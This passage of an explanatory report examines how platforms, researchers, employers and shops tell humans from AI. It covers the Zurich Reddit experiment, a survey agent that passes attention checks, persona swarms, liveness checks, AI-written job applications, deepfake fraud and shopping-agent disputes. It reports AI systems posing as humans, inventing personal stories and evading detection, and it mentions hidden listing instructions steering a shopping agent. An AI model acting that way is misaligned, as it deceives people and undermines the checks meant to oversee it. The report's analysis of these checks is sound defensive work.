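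The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators informed the forum on April 26, 2025. Users objected to the secrecy, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

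The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. Since a real manipulator wouldn't disclose the AI, this risk is a good reason to study persuasion in realistic conditions, but a much weaker reason to tell people invented stories of abuse without their consent, especially when outsiders can't properly check the findings.

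The case is also a useful test of the checks on people. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the researchers said a human had reviewed every comment before posting, so a liveness check would have found a live human at the keyboard. A limit of one account per person would have worked better, because the team would have needed 34 willing people. A current text detector might also have worked, since the median comment was 226 words long.

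### AI survey respondents

Online surveys have a similar problem, because researchers pay people they never meet to answer questions. The surveys usually include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree", to catch people who click without reading.

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (*PNAS*, 2025), Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood describes an AI agent he built to take online surveys. The agent adopts a persona with a given age, education and politics, keeps track of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

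Attention checks may slightly increase the share of AI agents in a survey's final sample. Suppose 5% of respondents are AI agents, and that the agents pass 99.8% of the time while people, who get bored, pass 90%. Removing everyone who fails raises the AI share to 5.5%, because nearly all those removed are human.

Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 AI responses, at about five cents per response, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The numbers are small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people with a one-point lead, the leader is ahead by 15 people, so 16 false responses for the other candidate are enough to reverse the lead. Reversing a ten-point lead would take 151. Money may be a more common motive than changing poll results, since someone who spends five cents to have an AI agent complete a survey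 that pays $1.50 keeps almost all of the payment.

The study shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI. Westwood recommends that researchers rely less on panels anyone can join. Some survey organisations instead invite people by post at randomly chosen addresses, which makes it much harder for one person to enrol under many identities. But an invited person can still have a chatbot answer the questionnaire.

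### Coordinated AI personas

Thirty accounts can make an opinion look popular in a way that one persuasive account can't. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns of groups of AI personas that have lasting identities, remember past conversations, share a goal and adjust their tactics to people's reactions. Older bot networks often posted identical text at the same time, which made them fairly easy to find. The new personas could each write differently and join communities months before their operators need them.

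The article reports no new experiment. It pairs existing evidence that language models can persuade people and maintain a persona with the prediction that somebody will combine these abilities in large, mostly autonomous networks. Each part is realistic, but the predicted effects, such as false consensus that changes what a community believes, are largely untested. The Zurich experiment can't fill this gap because its 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so its accounts almost never had the chance to agree with each other in public.

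Evidence from real campaigns suggests slower progress. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* summarises reports by OpenAI and the EU's diplomatic service. The networks use AI to build more believable personas and translate posts, and they slow down their activity so that it looks less automated. Most of their accounts still struggle to reach real audiences. However, the reports cover only networks that investigators found, so they would miss any that hid well.

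Schroeder and colleagues recommend looking for statistical signs of coordination across accounts, along with stronger proof that users are human. Coordination is probably the better thing to check, because even if each post looks human, thirty accounts promoting the same claim have to overlap in something, such as timing, targets or the people they follow. Honest activists also coordinate, though, so such a pattern is a reason to investigate but not enough to justify a ban.

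### What X has tried

Twitter, now X, used to give blue checkmarks to well-known accounts after confirming who they were. Since late 2022, anyone has been able to get one by buying a subscription. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over the checkmark. The Commission considered it deceptive because X called these accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data, which they would need to estimate how many accounts AI currently runs.

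Requiring payment has some value as a check, because thirty checkmarks at about $8 a month cost $240 every month, while thirty phone verifications cost $3 once. But the accounts may earn the money back. Elmas (2026) notes in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* that X unintentionally gave bot farms an incentive by sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts.

In November 2025, X began showing where accounts are based. According to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), the display also includes the date an account joined and its username changes. This can expose an account that is presented as an Ohio voter's but run from another continent. It provides little evidence of whether the operator is human, and users have reported wrong locations.

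In February 2026, X then banned accounts without a human operator. In July it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts that had been posting automated replies (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). The company posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026). Judging how well the campaign worked would also require knowing how many such accounts remained and how many of the 42,000 were run by people. If X had a million AI-run accounts, for example, it removed about 4% of them.

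The newest measure is a liveness check, which X introduced in October for accounts that its systems flag for "unusual or automated-looking activity", a phrase quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Users can submit a selfie video or unlock their phone with Face ID or Touch ID. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera, which would be less intrusive. Hutchinson adds that X's own Grok bot accounts may have worsened the problem the company is trying to solve.

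### How other services check accounts

Reddit announced a similar approach in March 2026. It asks accounts whose activity looks suspicious or automated to confirm that a human runs them, and it labels bots that operate openly. It favours methods such as passkeys, which are login keys that a person unlocks on their own device, because they don't reveal the person's name. Google and Meta use face videos for somewhat different purposes.

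| Service | Who must pass the check | Method | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Accounts flagged for automated-looking activity | Selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID | Presumably limits or suspension, given the February rule |
| Reddit | Accounts with suspicious activity | Passkey or an outside verification service | Possible restrictions |
| Google | Users who want certain features | Selfie video; text message as an alternative | A 30-day wait after two failed attempts |
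| Meta | Accounts whose ownership is in doubt | Video selfie, which can be matched to profile photos | Manual review or another method |

Google uses selfie videos to check that bots didn't create or use an account for abuse, according to its *Take, manage & use a selfie video*. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* describes a waiting period. Meta asks for a video if it suspects someone else has got into an account, according to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* says a successful match usually takes a minute. A match can show that the account's owner is back in control, but not that they have only one account.

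LinkedIn has put more effort into AI text. It now has a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*, and an executive has said it will show AI-generated posts to fewer people. These measures may reduce AI-generated posts by real people, but they don't test whether an account has a human owner.

None of these companies appears to publish how often its check rejects real people. An example shows why X and Reddit check only suspicious accounts. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 5% of them AI-run, and its software flags 80% of the AI accounts and 1% of the human ones. The software would flag 400,000 AI accounts and 95,000 human ones. If the liveness check wrongly rejects 4.8% of people, as one product did in the US government's tests, it would reject about 4,600 of the people flagged, compared with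 456,000 people if the platform checked everyone.

The drawback to these savings is that 100,000 AI accounts are never checked. Many of the other 400,000 could still pass if their operators appear in person, even if one person runs thirty accounts.

### Wrongful suspensions and people who need anonymity

Flagging an account can do more harm than the check that follows if the platform suspends the account before checking it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's automated systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. In *Truth Social's Bots Keep Banning Us for Being a Bot* (2026), the small news site Bureaucracy Times describes a milder case in which Truth Social twice banned it as a suspected bot and reinstated it after an appeal each time. Such reports can't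 establish an error rate, but the second shows that a successful appeal doesn't necessarily prevent the same mistake from recurring.

Some people are more likely than others to look suspicious. Search Engine Land lists travel, a new device and VPN use (a VPN is a service that hides where a connection comes from) among the things that can lock a real user out of Facebook. An activist who has fled abroad may do all three, while a fake account in a data centre can avoid them all if it is run from one machine in one country.

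X's country display creates a further risk for that activist. Human Rights Watch warns that it could help governments pursue exiled critics. Users can show a region instead of a country but apparently can't hide their location completely, and X is developing a warning that would mark accounts using a VPN. Human Rights Watch wants X to turn the feature off or let people opt out. An opt-out would also let foreign propagandists hide their location, though they can already disguise it by using a connection in the country they claim to be from. The display is therefore likely to catch careless operators and expose some people who have good reason to hide.

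A selfie check raises similar fears even if the company deletes the video. Someone who criticises a government anonymously has to trust that nobody will copy the video or demand it in court. Reddit's passkeys and the phone unlocking that X accepts are safer in this respect, because the face or fingerprint data normally stays on the phone. But they prove less, because one phone can unlock many accounts.

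### When participants suspect each other

Elmas studied which Twitter accounts people suspect of being bots, using records from Botometer, a public website that scored accounts on how much they resembled bots. After removing bulk searches by researchers and scripts, Elmas had about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts, made between September 2020 and June 2023.

People mostly checked established accounts. The median checked account was 1,418 days old and had 591 followers, compared with 728 days and 154 followers for Twitter accounts in general. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as a sign of a bot, were barely more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than among others (8.8%). Collective suspicion spiked most sharply around Elon Musk's dispute with Twitter over bots in 2022, so news about bots may lead people to suspect accounts they would otherwise have ignored.

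Accounts that drew suspicion from many people had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. Elmas takes this as evidence that the public notices real signs of automation. That is plausible, but the bot score is itself a detector's estimate, and some accounts may have been suspended because the people who suspected them also reported them. The records also end before AI-run accounts became common.

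Publicly accusing someone of being a bot has a different effect from checking privately. Elmas cites work by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that people on Twitter increasingly used "you're a bot" to discredit and dehumanise opponents in political arguments. This resembles the liar's dividend, because the existence of real bots gives people an excuse to dismiss a person without answering their argument.

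Even accurate AI labels can change how people take part in forums. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes a week with Pangram's browser extension, during which he stopped reading and answering posts and looked at the labels instead. One person's experience doesn't show how common this is, and a reader who skips AI-written posts may just be saving time. But if people also stop replying to each other, a forum can lose human conversation even when people write most of its replies.

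Someone accused of being a bot has few good ways to respond. Botometer let visitors dispute its results, and Elmas found that those who labelled an account human mostly relied on first-person statements about who they were. Such statements were still reasonable evidence in 2023, but the AI-run Zurich accounts later made similar claims in more than 40% of their comments.

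## Reviews, refunds, hiring and purchases

Shoppers, sellers and employers have to decide whether to pay, while forum users can ignore an account they distrust. Many of these payment decisions rely on things that used to take some effort to produce but that AI can now make with almost none, such as a detailed review, a photograph of a broken kettle or a carefully written job application.

### Why effort carries information

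In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an activity can be informative even if it has no other use. The activity has to be harder for people who lack the quality others are looking for. A degree, for example, can be evidence of ability if able people find it easier to get.

Suppose a shop wants to hire a freelancer to build a web page for its kettles. Half of the applicants are careful, and their work is worth $150 to the shop. The other half are careless, and their work is worth $50. The shop can't tell who is careful, but it can see whether an application discusses the details of the job. Writing such an application takes a careful applicant $2 worth of time and a careless one $15 worth. Each applicant has a one-in-ten chance of getting the job.

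- A careful applicant could earn $110 elsewhere, so a $150 job is worth an extra $40 to her. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth $4, which is more than the $2 it costs.
- A careless applicant who passed as careful would earn $150 instead of $50. A one-in-ten chance of an extra $100 is worth $10, which is less than $15, so he sends a generic application.

The shop can safely offer $150 to anyone who sends a detailed application. If a chatbot cuts the cost of writing one to ten cents for everyone, all the applicants will send detailed applications, including the half who are careless, and the shop should offer no more than their average value of $100.

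At that price the careful applicants leave, because they can earn $110 elsewhere. Only careless ones remain, so the shop lowers its offer to $50. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example. If the careful applicants could earn only $90 elsewhere, they would stay, and the shop would overpay the careless ones.

AI may also leave a good application harder for some applicants to produce than for others. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of the podcast empiricrafting, discusses work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who finds that generative AI can make signals less informative under some conditions and more revealing of skill under others. If a chatbot helped only applicants who already understood the job, for instance, employers could still use detailed applications to identify the careful ones.

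### Cover letters on a freelancing site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides the best evidence on which of these happens. It uses internal data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small online jobs with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Employers in this market have little time to choose. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes (*What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*).

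The researchers had a language model grade each proposal on nine criteria to measure how well it fitted the job. Five criteria counted double and were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post. The other four covered general matters such as grammar and relevant experience. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from another application got no credit for tailoring. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model disagreed with human graders no more than they disagreed with each other.

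The site's click records also showed how long each worker spent between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was only a minute and a half, but a worker's proposals usually scored higher when the worker spent longer. Hired workers who had spent longer were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore a rough sign of effort, which in turn suggested the worker would do a good job.

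| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a clearly better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in five-star completions per extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

("Clearly better" means one standard deviation higher. The "after" figures in the middle three rows come from jobs posted after March 26, 2024.)

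Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier average for all proposals. Of these, the ones that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge effort from the writing.

Galdin and Silbert found the same relationship between time and tailoring with simpler measures of text similarity, which makes it less likely that the result came from a language model scoring text by other language models more highly. A more serious problem is that other things changed between the two periods they compared, including the number of applications per job, which more than doubled. The timing still points to AI, since the same workers' scores rose sharply when the site introduced its writing tool in April 2023. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT or other outside tools.

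### What the hiring estimate is based on

The study's best-known result is that the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated rather than observed because the site's data don't include a direct measure of ability.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, in which able workers find it easier to write good proposals. They used the price and effort each worker chose to infer the worker's ability and the lowest price the worker would accept. They then removed written proposals from the model, kept everything else the same, and calculated what workers would charge and whom employers would hire.

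The simulation also shows a mild version of the effect Akerlof described, without a market collapse. Able workers tend to need slightly higher pay, so they lose out when employers have to choose mostly on price. Average pay falls by 5% and workers' total gains fall by 4%. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower pay roughly makes up for worse work. The market as a whole loses about 1%.

The real average winning bid fell by 4.6% between the two periods, close to the simulated 5%, but so much else changed that this could be a coincidence. The simulation is also more extreme than the real market because it assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, although in 2024 they were still willing to pay something for a better one. It leaves out any effect of AI on how well people write code. The 19% is best read as an estimate of what would happen if the signal disappeared completely.

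Other studies agree on the mechanism but not on who benefits. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used Freelancer.com data and found that access to the AI tool made employers more likely to respond to a worker's applications. *Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that AI improved cover letters but did not lead to more interviews, because the gains were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. The results may differ partly because only a minority of applications on Freelancer.com used the tool, so its users had an advantage that would shrink as others adopted it.

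Both studies found that AI improved the weakest applicants' letters most, which makes a good letter less informative. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. Applicants who write such letters have no easy way to prove they did so without AI.

### Product reviews

Specific details in a review used to suggest that the reviewer owned the product, because an owner could easily mention a kettle's stiff lid, while a paid reviewer had to invent something plausible. A chatbot can now invent such details for either of them, so they are weaker evidence of ownership.

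Pangram estimated in 2025 that AI had written about 3% of the most prominent reviews of best-selling Amazon products, and most of those had a "verified purchase" badge. This is a vendor's estimate, and many of the reviewers may be honest buyers who wanted help with their writing.

The most useful check is proof of purchase, because it makes fake reviews expensive again. If a seller makes $10 profit on a $40 kettle, giving one away costs $30. Thirty verified reviews from buyers the seller secretly refunded would cost $900, compared with $3.60 for thirty Amazon phone verifications. The seller would need 90 extra sales to recover the $900. Honest buyers pay nothing extra, but the check excludes people who bought the kettle elsewhere or received it as a gift.

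Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also prohibits paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive, a practice that proof-of-purchase checks don't detect. The penalty was up to $51,744 per violation when the rule took effect, so thirty fake reviews could in theory cost a business $1.55 million.

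The rule covers fake reviews written with AI but doesn't stop a real customer from using a chatbot to write a review. It sensibly draws the line between true and false accounts of a product. Its weak point is enforcement, because the Commission has to find the seller, who may be abroad and using an invented name, and a site that merely hosts the reviews is generally not liable.

### Refund claims

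A photo of a cracked kettle used to be decent evidence for a refund, because most people with an intact kettle would have had to break it or learn to edit photos. Now a customer can ask an AI tool to add the crack, and a reverse image search won't find an earlier copy.

An image detector is a poor replacement. In NewsGuard's test, the tool AI or Not caught every heavily edited image but wrongly flagged one of 15 authentic ones. If it did equally well on kettles, and 2% of 1,000 refund claims used faked damage, it would catch all 20 fakes but also flag about 65 honest customers. Roughly three in four of the flagged customers would be honest. It would probably also flag some customers who had used AI to brighten a photograph of real damage.

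Sellers can instead ask for something harder to fake, such as a short video of the kettle next to a handwritten order number, though video generators keep improving. Asking for the kettle back is a much stronger check, because the customer has to produce a broken object. But someone has to pay for postage, and an honest customer has to pack up the kettle and wait.

For cheap goods, it often makes sense not to check refund claims. If a check takes ten minutes of an employee's time, which costs $4, and 2% of claims are false, even a perfect check saves an average of only $0.80 per claim on a $40 kettle. It would pay for itself only if more than 10% of claims were false. On a $400 coffee machine, with the same 2% rate, it would save $8 per claim, more than it costs. But a seller known for never checking will probably attract more false claims.

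### Job applicants with borrowed identities

Checking that a job applicant is human does little to expose a false one, because a real person is usually behind the application. In July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice, a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote technology jobs. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept company laptops at her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States.

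In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 reported that it had hired such a worker. The applicant used a stock photograph altered with AI and the name of a real American, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The background check confirmed that the American existed and had a clean record, and the interviewers confirmed that the person on the screen resembled the photograph, but no step established that the face and the name belonged to the same person.

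A document and face check can close that gap, but it won't stop a real citizen from passing and then letting somebody else do the work. Employers can also require new staff to collect their laptops in person, and can phone former employers on numbers they have looked up themselves. Interviewers sometimes ask applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which used to disrupt altered video. This may still expose cheap tools but, like counting fingers, it will stop working as the software improves.

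A requirement to meet in person at least once is harder to get around, but it burdens honest people who chose remote work because they live far away, have a disability or care for a relative.

### Payments and new accounts

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after joining a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Before the call, the employee had distrusted an email asking for a secret transaction.

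The call was worse than no check, because it turned justified doubt into confidence. Inspecting the video more closely might have helped, but a company can protect itself without doing so. An employee can call the executive back on a number from the company's own directory, and the bank can require a second person's approval. These checks work even against a perfect fake, because the criminal would also have to control the real executive's phone or persuade the second approver.

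Banks have the same problem when they open accounts. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly forged identity documents meant to get through customer checks. It listed the use of third-party webcam software during a live check as a warning sign, because the customer may be feeding in false video. Some honest customers also use such software, for instance to blur the background, so the sign justifies another question rather than an immediate refusal.

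### When a real customer sends an AI agent

All these cases involve somebody pretending to be a person they are not. Shopping agents create the opposite problem. If a customer asks an AI agent to buy a kettle, the customer really wants it and will pay for it, but software places the order. A test for humanness should reject the agent, but that also turns away a paying customer.

The agent's maker can avoid this by making the agent look like a person, but then the shop has more trouble telling it from a bot that tests stolen cards. This problem started the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Browsers normally send each site a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the type of software visiting. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*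 (2026), the core of the dispute was that Perplexity chose not to use this line to reveal that an AI agent was active. If Perplexity had done so, Amazon could have blocked the agent.

Amazon complained in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Perplexity "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. Higher-court judges suspended the order during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the order out on August 4.

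The court's reasoning depends on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers guilty of a crime for using the software.

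The ruling applies only to the hacking laws and the facts then before the court, and the judges said the outcome could differ if Perplexity turned out to control the assistant more closely. A company whose agent loads Amazon's pages from the company's own servers might therefore lose a similar case. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

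Amazon has since turned to those terms. The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a good deal, because the ruling depended on how the court understood the technology.

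Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

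### Whether a shop should be able to refuse agents

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should let restaurants decide whether to take part. It also argues that agents may choose a worse price or delivery option, that they skip its personalised recommendations, and that they create security risks.

The Ninth Circuit found the evidence for these harms weak. Amazon's expert described only one security risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also argued that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks. The judges found it unclear whom customers would blame for a worse shopping experience if they had chosen to use an assistant. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity says that it keeps login details on the customer's own computer and that Amazon mainly wants to show people advertisements. Amazon also has its own tool,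 "Buy For Me", that shops from other brands for customers. Amazon clearly has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make its demand for transparency wrong.

The two sides disagree on whether an agent should identify itself and, separately, on whether a shop may then turn it away. Amazon has a strong case for identification, because a shop that can't recognise agents can't limit faulty ones and may treat the agents' customers as fraudsters. But if shops block agents that identify themselves, agents do better by hiding, so honest identification will spread only if shops usually let identified agents in.

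### Proving which agent it is and who authorised the purchase

A user-agent string is weak evidence anyway, because any program can send any text. Cloudflare and others have developed a stronger method called Web Bot Auth, which works roughly like this:

1. The agent's maker creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key, including the name of the shop and a time after which the signature expires.
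3. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature.

A bot that only claims to be a well-known agent will fail the check. But someone may misuse the key, as with signed photographs. An agent like Comet's runs on the customer's computer, where a determined owner could extract a key. Its maker would do better to keep the key on its own servers, which the agent has to contact for instructions anyway.

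The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that a customer asked for a kettle. Payment mandates are meant to show that. In Google's version, the Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer signs an instruction with a key that the agent can't use without her. She might authorise one kettle for at most $50, to arrive by Friday. The shop signs an offer stating the exact product and price. She approves that offer herself if she is available; otherwise, the agent can complete the purchase within the limits she signed. The shop and the payment company keep the records in case of a dispute.

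| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passed CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved the puzzle | Who is buying, and for whom |
| Agent's signature | Which maker's agent sent the request | Whether a customer asked for the purchase |
| Signed mandate | The customer's key approved the purchase or its limits | Whether she understood it, and whether the agent chose well |

For most purchases, the last row is the most useful. It lets the shop show that the customer authorised her agent to buy a $47 kettle, and lets her show that she didn't authorise one for $70. Whether a human clicked the button hardly matters to either of them. The Arup transfer would also have failed this kind of test, because the real chief financial officer hadn't approved it.

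Mandates don't settle every dispute. A dishonest listing could contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to buy a bad $49 kettle, and the purchase would still be within the mandate's limits. A thief with the customer's unlocked phone might be able to sign a mandate in her name. It also still matters whether buyers are human when a shop wants to limit purchases per person. A concert ticket seller may care more about whether one buyer is using a thousand agents than about whether each purchase has an authorised buyer.

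### Who pays for the checks

When a signal that takes little time to produce stops working, replacing it with a more demanding one takes someone more time. On Freelancer.com, the average job now attracts 63 applications, which take the applicants just over an hour in total. If the employer instead asked every applicant to take a one-hour unpaid test, the applicants would spend a total of 63 hours competing for a job that pays $108, and 62 of them would earn nothing. Other labour markets can have even more applicants per job. A Wharton economist writes in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* that firms sometimes have to choose among 250 or more candidates.

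Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, which let employers learn about workers on the job. This moves the cost to the employer, who may not be able to afford it either. Paying five finalists $15 each for a test would add $75 to a $108 job.

Employers could rely more on ratings from past jobs, which are free to check, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that ratings and other visible facts about workers explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on ratings would also shut out newcomers. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had never been hired on the site, and a tailored proposal had been one of the few ways for them to stand out.

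Small sellers have a similar disadvantage. A large marketplace can spread the cost of fraud software over millions of orders and compare a customer's refund claims across many shops. A seller with twenty orders a day sees only the claims made to it, and has to choose between accepting false claims and questioning honest customers. A marketplace that decides refunds and takes the money from the seller also has less reason to check claims carefully.

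Agent checks could favour large companies too. If big shops accept only agents on an approved list, a small developer will need permission from each shop, while Meta or Google can negotiate. A small shop may have to pay for software that verifies signatures and mandates, or lose customers whose agents can't buy from it.
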